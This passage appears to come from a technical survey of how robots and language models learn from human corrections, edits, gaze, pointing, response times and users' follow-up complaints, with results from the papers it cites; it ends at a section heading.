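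A robot without the right feature can learn something the person never meant. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy et al., 2018) describes a woman who pushes a robot arm away from her body. The robot has no feature for its distance from people. The push also moves the arm slightly closer to the table, a distance the robot does measure, so it infers that she wants the arm to stay close to the table. The robot that interpreted concern for a sleeping cat as a dislike of rugs made the same kind of error. Tracking uncertainty doesn't prevent this, because the robot compares only the explanations it has, and all of them may be wrong.

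Bobu and colleagues' remedy rests on the assumption that people don't waste effort. If the woman had wanted the arm nearer the table, she would have pushed it straight down. The robot therefore calculates the gentlest push that would have produced the same change in the features it knows, and compares this with the actual push:

β̂ = k / ( 2 · ( ‖u‖² − ‖u*‖² ) )

Here u is the actual push, u* is the gentlest equivalent, the double bars denote the strength of a push, and k is the number of directions in which the person can push. Suppose there are two directions and the robot's model includes only height. A push of 3 units down and 1 sideways has a squared strength of 10, while its gentlest equivalent, 3 units straight down, has 9, so β̂ is 1. A push of 1 unit down and 3 sideways also has a squared strength of 10, but its gentlest equivalent has only 1, so β̂ is 0.11. The second push is a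 poor way to lower the arm and was probably meant to correct something other than height.

β̂ estimates the rationality parameter of the choice formula for a single push, but here a low value may mean that the person is acting sensibly for a reason the robot can't represent. The robot converts β̂ into a probability that the push concerned a known feature, using pushes for which researchers knew the answer. It then makes nearly the full update if that probability is high and hardly any if it is low.

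To collect those pushes, Bobu and colleagues asked twelve people to correct one thing at a time: the arm's distance from the table, its distance from the person or the angle of the cup. They then ran the calculation on the recordings while hiding different features from the robot, so the same push could be relevant in one run and irrelevant in another. β̂ was significantly higher for relevant pushes and close to zero for most irrelevant ones. The irrelevant pushes still changed the known features noticeably, so a robot that learned from every push would have learned from them too.

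In a second experiment, twelve people corrected a robot in four tasks, two of which concerned a feature it lacked. The cautious robot ended up significantly closer to the desired motion in those two tasks than one that always made the full update, but caution made no measurable difference in the other two. People also reported having to undo fewer unwanted changes with the cautious robot.

Caution keeps the robot from learning the wrong lesson, but it still doesn't know that the woman wants more space, and she will have to push it again next time. The test can also miss a relevant push. Relevant pushes varied widely in efficiency, so a clumsy push about height may look irrelevant. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020), a longer version of the work, extends the idea to demonstrations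 and describes the opposite error, in which a wish the robot can't represent can fit one of its existing explanations fairly well, so that the mismatch looks like ordinary clumsiness. This error becomes more likely as the robot's range of explanations grows, and only a larger and more varied set of corrections can expose it.

Mehta and Losey avoid the fixed list of features by training a neural network as the reward model. It learns to score the person's motion above slightly altered versions of it, whatever the reason for the correction. This removes the missing-feature problem in principle, but a flexible model needs more evidence, and one push provides very little. Bobu and colleagues point out that a single correction is compatible with a huge number of missing features.

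### When the person steps in

In the work described so far, the robot learns only from where the arm went after the person took hold of it. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* tests how much more the robot can learn from the moments before the intervention. It uses 876 corrections from 120 people, who watched a robot arm pick up and place objects and could interrupt it at any time.

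The study turns each correction into comparisons in four ways. Two assume that the person's motion after the interruption was better than the rest of the robot's plan, either as a whole or at each of 30 matching points. The other two use only the motion before the interruption. One assumes that the robot's behaviour got steadily worse until the person interrupted, and the other that it improved for a while and then got worse. A small neural network then learns to give a higher value to the better side of each comparison.

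Nobody can directly observe a person's true values, so the study tests the learned values on two other tasks. These are inferring where the person wanted the object to go and predicting how many seconds remain before the person intervenes. Lower numbers are better in both columns, and the results come from the runs used to choose the settings.

| Source of the comparisons | Error in inferring the goal | Error in forecasting the interruption |
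|---|---|---|
| Corrected motion against the plan, as wholes | 0.70 | 1.12 s |
| Corrected motion against the plan, point by point | 0.07 | 1.18 s |
| Steady decline before the interruption | 0.16 | 0.94 s |
| Rise and then decline before the interruption | 0.24 | 1.11 s |

The way people corrected the robot was most useful for finding the goal, and the timing of their corrections was most useful for forecasting. The study then combined the point-by-point comparisons with those based on steady decline. The combination did well on both tasks, including with people whose corrections were not in the training data, but it was not significantly better on either task than steady decline alone. The timing of a correction alone seems to have carried much of the information.

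Two features of the design limit this conclusion. The training procedure used the true goal of each task, which a robot in a home would not have. Every recording in the forecasting test ended in a correction, so the model never had to predict whether people would step in, only when. No robot has yet acted on the learned values, either.

### Why corrections reach situations that recordings miss

Good drivers seldom leave the road, so recordings of them contain few examples of how to get back on it. A system trained to copy these recordings lacks the examples it needs once its small errors have built up. A person who corrects the system's own driving supplies those examples.

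*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gave this argument its classic mathematical form. Suppose a task has T steps, each step can lose at most 1 point, and a system that copies an expert errs with probability ε in situations the expert visits. After one error, the system may end up in unfamiliar situations and keep making errors until the task ends. It has about T chances to make that first error, and each can lead to up to T steps of lost points, so the system can lose up to T²ε more points than the expert.

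Their method, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), changes where the examples come from.

1. The expert performs the task and the machine learns to copy the recordings.
2. The machine performs the task, and the expert labels the situations it gets into with the action they would have taken.
3. The machine retrains on all the examples so far, and the process returns to the second step.

If the machine's error rate in the situations it reaches by its own actions is ε, its extra loss over T steps is at most uTε, where u is the most that one mistake can add to that loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With 100 steps, an error rate of 1% and a u of 1, this limit is 1 point, compared with 100 for copying the expert.

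That comparison flatters DAgger somewhat. The two error rates refer to different situations, and 1% may be harder to reach in the odd places where a learner ends up. If a mistake is impossible to repair, u can be as large as T and the advantage disappears. Both figures are also worst cases. But Ross and colleagues found an advantage in practice too, when they taught programs to steer in a racing game and to play *Super Mario Bros.*

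#### The case for plain copying

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the gap can vanish. Their result requires three conditions:

- The machine trains with logarithmic loss, the penalty that language models and most reward models already use.
- The expert always does the same thing in the same situation, and the machine is capable of representing that behaviour exactly.
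- The machine uses the same parameters at every step, as nearly all modern systems do.

The proof is based on whole runs instead of single steps. The machine's run and the expert's run are identical until the first moment they would act differently. The chance that they disagree somewhere in a run is therefore the same whether the machine or the expert is in control, so recordings of the expert are enough to estimate it. If this chance is 1% and the whole task is worth 100 points, the machine loses at most 1 point on average, the same as in the DAgger example.

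This is consistent with the older bound, since an error rate of 1% per step can still be disastrous over 100 steps. But under Foster and colleagues' conditions, a longer recording also contains more examples of the same behaviour, so the error rate per step can fall as the task gets longer. They also prove that no interactive method can do better in general under these conditions, even when mistakes are easy to repair. In their experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, copying did not become less accurate as tasks got longer.

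People rarely meet the second condition, since they may go left round an obstacle one day and right the next. Foster and colleagues prove that with inconsistent experts, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the task's length. In the worst case, this is also true of interactive methods. Foster and colleagues suggest that interaction is more likely to help when the machine can't represent the expert's behaviour exactly or needs to explore.

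#### What later results restored

Foster and colleagues measure data in whole runs. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, count individual labels instead, and by that measure interaction regains its advantage. Their method lets the machine perform the task, then asks the expert to label a single moment from the run. Neighbouring moments are usually similar, so labelling them all wastes effort the expert could spend on the machine's next attempt.

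The advantage of interaction depends on how much labels cost. Li and Zhang expect an interactive label to cost more than one step of a recording, because the expert has to be available on demand. Their guarantee favours interaction if the ratio of the two costs is well below R/μ, where R is the value of the whole task and μ is the value lost in recovering from one mistake. If a task is worth 100 points and each mistake loses 1 point, interactive labels could be many times more expensive and still worth buying. In four simulated control tasks, the method often performed as well as copying with half as many labels, although the gains were smaller in the easier tasks. The expert in those tests was another trained network, so the results don't reflect the delays and fatigue of a human expert.

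Copying an expert is harder for robots that move smoothly. A program choosing the next word can match the expert exactly, but a motor command is a number on a continuous scale, so the copy will always be slightly off. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that these small differences can grow exponentially with the length of the task. This can happen even in a system where disturbances die out by themselves, if the copy is a smooth rule that always gives the same command in the same state. The result covers any method that learns only from recordings, including those that infer a reward function first.

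The proof uses two systems that look the same in the expert's recordings but need opposite responses to a disturbance. A machine that has only the recordings can't distinguish them, so whatever it learns will make one of them unstable. In a simulation of such a system, sending no commands eventually worked better than any learned policy.

Some solutions don't require a person to correct the system. Simchowitz and colleagues show that copying works if the expert's recordings are varied enough, and their experiments suggest that committing to several actions at a time, as many current robots do, also helps. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) takes up both ideas, arguing that a better learning procedure alone can't solve the problem. But Simchowitz and colleagues prove that recordings of the expert alone are not enough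 in the worst case if the system is itself unstable, meaning that disturbances grow unless something counteracts them.

Foster and colleagues' walker also used continuous commands but showed no exponential growth, so such growth is possible but does not always occur. The argument for live corrections is strongest when the machine is unstable or the expert's time is scarce, and weakest when a language model has plenty of consistent examples to copy.

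### Edits to text and code

When a user rewrites part of a draft, the system has both its own version and a better one. Losey and colleagues point out that their update rule matches one from coactive learning, which Shivaswamy and Joachims introduced for systems whose users return improved versions of their proposals. The same rule could therefore apply to an email draft. If the user cuts it from 200 words to 90 without changing its tone, the weight on length changes but the weight on tone does not.

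The grounding function is simpler than for a push, because the edited text is something the system could have written, but the other difficulties remain. A user may delete a paragraph because it is confidential, and a system with no feature for confidentiality will infer that the user likes short emails. Editing also takes effort, so people fix what bothers them most and leave the rest. The edited draft is better than the original, but it may be far from what the user would have written.

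*Evolving GitHub Copilot's next edit suggestions through custom model training* describes how the source of such data matters. GitHub wanted a model that predicts a programmer's next change as they type, and first trained one on pull requests, which are finished changes that programmers submit for review. This model performed worse than a general language model without the training. It tended not to edit unfinished code and often suggested nothing.

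Pull requests contain the final result of editing but not the intermediate steps, their order or the attempts that programmers abandoned. They also include almost no cases in which the right move was to leave the code alone, so it is odd that the model turned out too cautious about editing rather than too eager. The training data may have contained too little half-written code for the model to learn how to handle it.

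GitHub then recorded staff volunteers as they edited code. A model trained on these sessions was the first to beat the general models, and a smaller set of carefully chosen sessions worked better than a larger, less selective one. Both the sessions and the pull requests were recorded feedback that the model in training could not influence, so the improvement came from the sessions' richer content.

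Later versions also learned from a large language model that graded their suggestions. GitHub tested each release against the version then in use:

| Change in | April release | May release | November release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestions shown | +17.9% | −18.8% | −24.5% |
| Acceptance rate | +10.0% | +23.2% | +26.5% |
| Rate of hiding suggestions | −17.5% | −20.0% | −25.6% |

The acceptance rates partly reflect how often the model made a suggestion, so their rise does not by itself show steady progress. If the rate is the share of displayed suggestions that programmers accepted, and the percentages are relative changes, the total number accepted rose by about 30% in April, did not change in May, and fell by about 4% in November. The last two releases gave programmers about as much help as before with far fewer interruptions. Many had asked for this, although others had wanted a more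 assertive model.

MILE, a method that Korkmaz and Bıyık published in 2025, also trains a robot's policy on both the moments when a supervisor takes over and those when they don't. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* describes MILE as learning both what the person would prefer and what they expect the robot to do. The person is likely to intervene when the preferred behaviour is better than the expected behaviour by more than a threshold, which accounts for the effort of intervening. Their corrective actions provide further evidence of what they prefer.

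The 2026 study adapted MILE to its own data as a baseline. The combined method did significantly better than this baseline on both tasks, and the adapted version became worse at inferring goals for people it had not seen in training. The original MILE learns policies and the adapted version learns values, so these results are only indirect evidence about the original.

The threshold lets a robot treat the lack of a correction as weak approval, since the supervisor may have noticed a flaw and thought it too small to fix. But the intervention formula, at least in the adapted version, has no term for whether the supervisor was watching, so a robot that spilled coffee while the supervisor was looking away would still count the lack of a correction in its favour.

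## Gaze, pointing and other signs of attention

A robot that treats a missing correction as approval needs to check whether its supervisor was watching, and the supervisor's gaze could often show this. Gaze is an attention cue, meaning observable behaviour that indicates what a person is attending to. Other attention cues include pointing, the path of a mouse cursor and the time a person takes to choose. People point on purpose, but most of the other cues are implicit feedback.

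An attention cue may show what a person is looking at, what they are referring to or what they want. Suppose someone stares at a knife near the edge of a table because they fear it will fall. If they say "Could you move that?", the stare also shows what "that" refers to. But a robot that treats long looks as a sign of liking will wrongly conclude that they are happy with where the knife is.

Suppose a robot initially thinks it equally likely that a person wants to use a knife, fears it will fall or doesn't care about it. The person stares at the knife with probability 0.6 if they want to use it or fear it will fall, and with probability 0.1 if they don't care. After the robot sees them stare, Bayes' rule lowers the probability that they don't care from 0.33 to 0.08 and raises the other two to 0.46 each. The robot has learned that the knife probably matters to the person, but not whether they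 want it closer or further away.

*Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić, 2025) lists facial expressions among the ways to convey preferences to a robot. But a frown alone doesn't show what the person is frowning at, so the robot would also need to know where they are looking.

Engineers use attention cues to train models in three ways. They give more weight to the parts of an input that people look at, use gestures to work out what words refer to, or give the cues to a reward model as extra input.

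### What a pointing finger refers to

A robot cannot tell which behaviour "Bring me that" refers to until it knows which object the person means. Pointing can identify the object, and so supply part of the grounding function.

In *The SocialAI School*, Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2023) tested whether an agent that learns to follow pointing in some situations can do so in others. In their grid worlds, a scripted partner points to whichever of two objects gives access to an apple. The agent practised with five kinds of object, including boxes, switches and levers. It also learned to use a single door with no partner present. It succeeded in 95.2% of the training rooms. When a partner pointed to one of two doors, it succeeded 45.2% of the time, about as often as by guessing. The agent could use doors and follow pointing to other objects, but it could not combine the two skills.

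The agent also failed a test of joint attention, in which both partners know they are attending to the same thing. Its partner gave useful hints if the two had first made contact and random hints otherwise, but the agent did not distinguish the useful hints from the random ones well enough to solve the task.

Kovač and colleagues gave GPT-4 a similar test in which the partner named the colour of the correct box instead of pointing. GPT-4 succeeded in 15 of 20 trials after seeing examples with the same kind of box, and in 11 of 20 when the examples with a partner involved other objects. A difference of four trials is weak evidence, but the second result is again close to chance.

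Later models do better than chance at identifying what a finger is pointing at. In *Do MLLMs Understand Pointing?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) showed models first-person images of a hand pointing at something and asked about the object. They also trained some models on about 8,600 simulated images.

| | Simulated images | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 31% | 29% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | 72% |
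| Qwen3-VL-32B | 58% | 64% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B after training on simulated images | 82% | 72% |
| People | 96% | 96% |

Unlike the grid-world agent, Qwen3-VL carried some of its training over to a new setting. It gained 24 points on simulated images but only 8 on photographs, where it did no better than Gemini 3 Pro, which had not received the training. The models' most common errors were choosing an object next to the finger and ignoring the gesture. In one photograph, a user pointed at a white jacket but the finger appeared closer to a brown one, and both Gemini 3 Pro and an untrained Qwen model got it wrong. These figures are for the Gemini 3 generation, and newer models may do better.

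Models also have trouble following gaze. For *Vision-Language Models Mistake Head Orientation for Gaze Direction*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025) took 1,360 photographs of people looking at one of several objects on a table, sometimes with the head turned towards a different object. The models did much worse than people, mainly because they relied on the direction of the head instead of the eyes. A robot that did the same would miss a sideways glance at a knife. *Eyes on VLM* (2026) finds that general models are far worse than specialised ones at locating exactly what someone is looking at, but come much closer at recognising social gaze, such as two people looking at each other.

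### Whether pointing adds anything to words

How much pointing helps depends on how specific the instruction is. If there are four cups on a table, "the blue one" may be enough to identify the right cup, but "that one" could mean any of the four, and pointing can then provide the missing two bits of information.

*Beyond Language* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tried to measure this with 15,338 first-person images, nearly two thirds of which contained at least two objects of the same kind. The model had to draw a box around the target, given the position of the pointing hand, a vague phrase such as "that boy", both or neither. A box counted as correct if its overlap with the true box was more than half of the area the two covered together.

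| Given with the image | Qwen3-VL-4B | People |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 57% | – |
| Position of the hand | 61% | 92% |
| Words | 68% | 93% |
| Both | 70% | 91% |

Giving the model the hand's location as well as the words adds only two percentage points. This gain doesn't measure the value of pointing itself, because the hand was visible in every image and the model had access to the gesture even in the "words" condition. Measuring that value would have required removing the hand from the images. People did equally well in all three conditions, probably because they could see where the finger was pointing.

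The models did benefit from help in using the gesture. Li, Liu and colleagues had Qwen3-VL first estimate the direction of the finger, then extend a line from the hand and check which objects on that line matched the words. On photographs taken with smart glasses, this method was right 82% of the time, compared with 70% for the best of the other models.

### Options that people look into

Dennler and colleagues found a way to use attention whether or not it is favourable. They asked 25 people to design signals for Kuri, a wheeled robot that helps to find items around a room. For each of four messages, such as that the robot was searching, people chose a video for its screen, a sound and a head movement from a library of thousands. The interface displayed up to a hundred options at once, and people could try any of them on the robot.

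Trying an option is an exploratory action, which shows that the option seemed worth a closer look. The person may have liked it or wondered what the robot could do, so the algorithm doesn't treat trying an option as preferring it. It takes two options that a person tried and one that they passed over, or one they tried and two they passed over, and trains a network to represent the matching pair as more similar to each other than to the third. These representations become the features of a reward function, and each new user's choices determine the weights. Bajcsy and colleagues had to give their robot such features in advance.

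People performed an average of 73 exploratory actions each, at about 9 seconds per action, but answered only 15 direct questions about which of three options they liked best, at 27 seconds per question. To test the features, Dennler and colleagues asked 42 other people to rank robot behaviours, then measured how quickly a reward function, a weighted sum of features, came to match each person's favourite. Features that drew on exploratory actions came first in 13 of 15 comparisons with features learned in other ways.

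That count slightly overstates the method's performance, because the researchers tested three versions and no single one was best in every comparison. When they used a more flexible reward model to predict rankings of head movements, features from an untrained network did just as well. The method may also misjudge which options a person was choosing between, since they may never have scrolled down to some of them. And people who already know a robot well may have little reason to explore.

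### How long a choice takes

The time a person takes to choose may reveal how strong their preference is. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) gives the example of shoppers, who tend to skip a product quickly if they strongly prefer to do without it.

The usual explanation is the drift-diffusion model, in which a person gathers noisy evidence until it favours one option by a fixed amount. The evidence builds up faster when the gap in reward is larger. In the version used in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026), choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, and a gap of d gives

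average time = tanh(d/2) / (2d)

The time makes it possible to tell apart strong preferences that look the same in people's choices:

| Gap in reward | Chance of choosing the better option | Average time (arbitrary units) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.23 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.12 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.06 |

Telling a gap of 4 from a gap of 8 would take a great many choices, but the average time for a gap of 8 is half as long. As with the knife, the cue shows how much something matters and the choice shows the direction.

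Real response times also include reading, hesitation and interruptions, and some people are slower than others. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares times only within groups of comparable choices, such as those made by one annotator. It sorts each group from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to put a larger gap between the scores of the two options when the choice was faster. With simulated times, this method needed 61 to 83% as much data as ordinary training to reach the same results.

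The method performed poorly with response times recorded from real annotators. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues suspect this is because the annotators also had to rate the strength of their preferences and justify them, so the recorded times included much more than the decision. Agreement among four annotators was a better sign of preference strength and raised accuracy on a separate benchmark by 3 percentage points. However, this requires four people to judge every pair, whereas response times take almost no effort to record.

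### Weighting the words that hold a reader's attention

Readers dwell on some words of an answer more than others, and a reward model might predict their preferences better if it knew which ones. In *Seeing Eye to AI*, Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues (2024) gave a reward model an estimate of how long readers would spend on each word. Its accuracy rose from 65.5% to as much as 71.5% on one set of comparisons, and from 53.3% to 62.4% on another.

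A second network, trained on recordings of people reading other texts, produced these estimates. Its only input was the text that the reward model already had, so it added no information about the person who made the choice. The estimates may still help by directing the reward model to patterns in the text that it would otherwise need more data to find.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling*, changed how this attention is shared among the words. Readers of English take in about 4 letters to the left of the point they are looking at and about 15 to the right. The new method therefore spreads each word's estimated reading time over its neighbours. A word at distance d receives a share proportional to

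exp( −d² / 2σ² )

where σ sets the width of the spread. The model learns one width for each side. In the best-performing setting, these averaged 0.80 on the left and 3.47 on the right. A word two places to the right then receives 85% as much weight as the word itself, and one two places to the left receives 4%.

Average accuracy over six training runs rose from 69.2% to 74.8%. The match with human vision seems to explain little of this gain, because a spread equally wide on both sides reached 74.2%. On another data set, the learned spread extended further to the left. Spreading also smooths out errors in the estimated reading times, which may be the main benefit. None of the five versions that Lee and colleagues compared used shuffled reading times, a control that would have shown how much the improvement depends on attention.

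### Measured gaze and mouse movements in a reward model

In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recruited participants online to ask language models about topics they had chosen and compare pairs of answers. A website logged their mouse position and webcam-estimated gaze ten times a second. Participants tended to spend more time on the answer they preferred and to read further into it.

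The researchers trained reward models to predict 695 of these choices. They then used the predictions to train eight small language models with DPO, and had an AI judge score the answers from 1 to 10.

| Evidence | Accuracy in predicting choices | Average gain in score after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the answers | 55% | 0.12 |
| Gaze, without mouse | 61% | 0.11 |
| Mouse, without gaze | 63% | 0.35 |
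| Gaze and mouse | 64% | 0.19 |
| The participants' stated choices | – | 0.11 |

Gaze slightly improved the predictions but roughly halved the gain from training, possibly because the reward model had fitted noise in the webcam data. The 64% accuracy is probably too high because Chang and colleagues selected the 50 most useful features from all the data, including the parts they later used for testing. Accuracy was 61% when they used every feature, which avoids this problem.

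The last row doesn't establish that mouse movements reveal preferences better than people's own answers do, because the training method gave more weight to confident predictions, while the stated choices came with no measure of confidence. The score also reflects an AI judge's preferences, which may differ from the participants'.

A reward model that takes measured gaze as input can't score an answer until somebody has read it, so it loses one of the main advantages of RLHF. Estimated gaze is available for every answer but, unlike measured gaze, contains no information about the individual reader.

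### Calibration, reading habits and privacy

Webcam tracking needs calibration in every session because it depends on the camera, the screen and head position. Chang and colleagues required an accuracy of at least 70% and still removed 24 of their 83 participants after checking the gaze data and the summaries people had written. Laboratory equipment gives cleaner data, but from fewer people. Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) used such equipment in *OASST-ETC Dataset* to record the gaze of 24 people as they judged answers from language models, and also found that participants read preferred and rejected answers differently.

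Even accurate measurements are hard to compare between people. Some of Chang and colleagues' participants read steadily to the end, some kept going back, and some barely read the answer. A system that treated long reading times as approval would overestimate how much slow readers liked the answers. Comparing two answers read by the same person removes part of this problem, but layout and length also affect the measurements. Participants read the answer on the left faster than the one on the right, and the mouse followed their gaze closely only when an answer was long enough to need scrolling.

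Companies have an incentive to collect signs of attention, since only 1 to 3% of users rate the answers they receive. Users can't withhold their eye movements as they can a rating, because they have to move their eyes to read an answer. Chang and colleagues obtained consent and did not record video, but they warn that their results may encourage companies to track people without asking. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) points out that mouse movements alone can reveal who somebody is, so removing names may not be enough to protect people's privacy.

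## Users' replies in recorded conversations

Few people rate a chatbot's answers, but many react to them in their next message. One WildChat user who had asked for a 2,000-word essay replied to the result with "i said 2000 + word". This reply shows what was wrong with the essay and how to fix it, and no developer had to pay for the feedback.

### How often users explain what was wrong

Jin and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort the follow-up messages in WildChat into four types.

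| Type of message | Share of all user messages | Example |
|---|---|---|
| First request | 27.1% | – |
| New request | 40.4% | A greeting, then "write a long poem about AI" |
| New attempt with feedback | 26.5% | "i said 2000 + word" |
| New attempt without feedback | 4.8% | "give me 20 more", sent again with nothing added |
| Praise | 1.25% | "Thank you" |

Messages in which users try again and give feedback outnumber praise by 21 to one, partly because satisfied users tend to leave. These new attempts make up 83% of user messages after the fifth turn.

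A complaint can be hard to tell from an ordinary next question. GPT-4o compared each follow-up with the user's first request but was not given the answer in between. In one of Jin and colleagues' examples of feedback, a user asked what wearing a hood means in a fictional world, then asked how its social classes view the habit. That user may have been dissatisfied or just curious.

Other counts differ widely. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled 34 WildChat conversations by hand and found feedback in 30 of the 34 second messages. These conversations were longer than average, and the paper's definition of feedback includes requests for clarification. Two labellers agreed fairly well on what counted as feedback (kappa 0.70, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). On the same task, GPT-4o-mini missed 64% of the feedback, and 39% of the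 messages it flagged contained none.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *DRIFT* that users expressed dissatisfaction in 12% of conversations and satisfaction in 5%, based on labels produced with the help of GPT-4. Complaints are more common than praise in every count, but the size of the gap depends on who labels the conversations and how.

### Rewriting the answer that drew the complaint

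Jin and colleagues turn complaints into the kind of comparison that DPO can use. Their method has four steps.

1. Find the messages in which a user tries again and gives feedback.
2. Ask the model in training, Llama-3.1-8B, to revise the poor answer in light of the complaint. The instructions tell it not to mention the complaint and to follow safety guidelines even if the user suggests otherwise.
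3. Score both versions with a reward model that also receives a short summary of what this user tends to like. Discard the pair if the rewrite scores lower than the original, or if the pair fails other quality checks.
4. Train the model with DPO to prefer the rewrite, giving it the summary and the conversation as it stood before the complaint.

The last step trains the model to produce the better answer without the complaint in its input, so it learns to give that answer at the first attempt, without the user having to ask.

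Jin and colleagues did not want to train Llama on ChatGPT's writing, so they kept the users' messages and replaced all the assistant's answers with new ones from Llama. This weakens the link between complaint and answer, because the users were complaining about answers that are no longer in the data. If ChatGPT's essay was too short but Llama's was not, the complaint about length does not apply to Llama's essay.

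To test the trained model, Jin and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 compare its answers with ChatGPT's original ones in conversations they had set aside.

| Training | Win rate against ChatGPT's answers |
|---|---|
| None | 32.5% |
| Pairs with a new answer written from scratch | 46.3% |
| Pairs with an answer rewritten using the complaint | 52.0% |

The model in the middle row was trained the same way, except that it wrote its new answers without seeing the old answer or the complaint. About 70% of the improvement therefore did not depend on what users had complained about. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a general test in which an AI judge compares answers with those of a reference model, complaints made almost no difference (35.2% against 34.7%). Ten people who compared answers preferred the trained model to the untrained one 73% of the time, but they did not compare it with the model trained on answers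 written from scratch.

Filtering mattered more than the complaints did. Without it, the gain in the test on WildChat conversations fell from 23.4 points to 2.5. Jin and colleagues explain that users' messages include vague prompts, harmful suggestions and feedback that contradicts earlier requests. They also count signals "misaligned with common expectations" as noise, so filtering them out may also remove some of what was particular to the user. The model learned more from messages by 1,268 users than from the same number of messages by ten users.

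The method also worked with complaints that didn't say how to fix the problem. Jin and colleagues simulated users who looked at 10,000 faulty solutions to mathematics problems and pointed out only which step was wrong. After training on the revised solutions, the model's average accuracy on four reasoning tests rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. The experiment did not compare the revised solutions with solutions written from scratch.

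DRIFT uses even less of what users wrote. It trains on pairs in which the rejected answer is one that drew a complaint and the preferred answer is a new one from the current model. After each round of training, the improved model writes new preferred answers. This raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on WildBench, a test of difficult requests from real users, from 48.7 to 51.7. DRIFT normally gives the model the complaint when generating the preferred answer, but leaving the complaint out made little difference.

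A rival method that used praised answers as the preferred answers lowered the score to 37.9 after two rounds. This suggests that complaints make better training data than praise, but the recorded answers came from older versions of ChatGPT, and a newer model may improve simply by moving away from them, whether or not anybody complained. Wang and colleagues also applied their method to a data set without user complaints, in which GPT-4 had scored the answers, and the WildBench score still reached 50.9.

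### Comparing each word before and after the complaint

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that relies on language models' ability to correct an answer once the user's reply is part of their input. The method uses no rewrites or reward models.

1. Take an answer from the log, together with the conversation before it and the user's next message.
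2. Calculate the probability that the model in training gives to each word of the answer.
3. Add the user's next message to the prompt, marked as a message from the future, and calculate the probabilities of the same words again.
4. Train the model, without that message, to make a word more likely if its probability rose and less likely if it fell.

The training signal for the i-th word is

A_i = log [ π( y_i | x, o, y_<i ) / π( y_i | x, y_<i ) ]

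Here π is the probability the model gives to a word, x is the conversation up to the answer, y_i is the i-th word, y_<i is the part of the answer before it, and o is the user's next message. (Strictly, the method works on tokens, which can be parts of words or punctuation marks.)

In Kleine Buening and colleagues' example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants a YES or a NO. The assistant writes "YES, water is wet", and the user objects: "I said YES or NO only." With probabilities invented for illustration, the signal might look like this:

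| Part of the answer | Probability before the objection | Probability after it | A_i |
|---|---|---|---|
| "YES" | 0.70 | 0.80 | +0.13 |
| The comma after "YES" | 0.60 | 0.05 | −2.48 |

The answer should have ended where the comma appears, so the comma receives a strong negative signal, while "YES" receives a weak positive one. A single score of −1 would have penalized the whole answer, including the correct part.

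The method also handles some replies that contain no feedback. In one case, a user asked for an email to a teammate and then for the product of 27 and 4. Showing the model the second request hardly changed the probabilities it gave to the words in the email, so the request produced almost no learning signal. But the method occasionally treats a change of topic as mild approval, producing a weakly positive signal.

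Kleine Buening and colleagues relate their signal to the choice formula by treating the user's reply as a choice among possible replies. If users choose replies roughly according to that formula, and the model uses the reply exactly as Bayes' rule requires, the average signal for a whole answer equals its reward minus a normalising term. They describe these assumptions as idealised. The normalising term differs between answers, so a stronger signal does not necessarily mean a higher reward.

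#### Results after 14,000 conversations

The main experiments used 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback, a subset of WildChat selected for signs of user feedback. In these conversations, users followed up on about 50,000 answers. The table also includes a run on the same number of conversations drawn at random from WildChat.

| Test | Qwen3-8B, selected conversations | Qwen3-4B, selected conversations | Qwen3-8B, random conversations |
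|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general quality) | 49.3 → 51.9 | 37.9 → 46.1 | 49.3 → 50.7 |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 83.9 → 85.0 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 83.9 → 84.5 |
| Arena-Hard, mathematics and code | 14.0 → 15.5 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 14.0 → 13.4 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 13.7 → 16.2 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 13.7 → 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 62.5 → 63.3 | 58.1 → 58.0 | 62.5 → 62.4 |

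Qwen3-8B improved on every test when it learned from the selected conversations, but got worse at mathematics and code when it learned from the random ones. The smaller Qwen3-4B improved most on AlpacaEval but also got worse at mathematics and code. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that smaller models are worse at working out what a follow-up implies about the previous answer. If so, a model's ability to understand complaints would limit how much it can learn from them.

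When the researchers trained Qwen3-4B to imitate the recorded answers directly, its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9, so the gains did not come from copying those answers. Training on replies shuffled between conversations would have been a stronger test, because it would have shown how much of the gain depends on what users wrote.

### The dispute over whether complaints help

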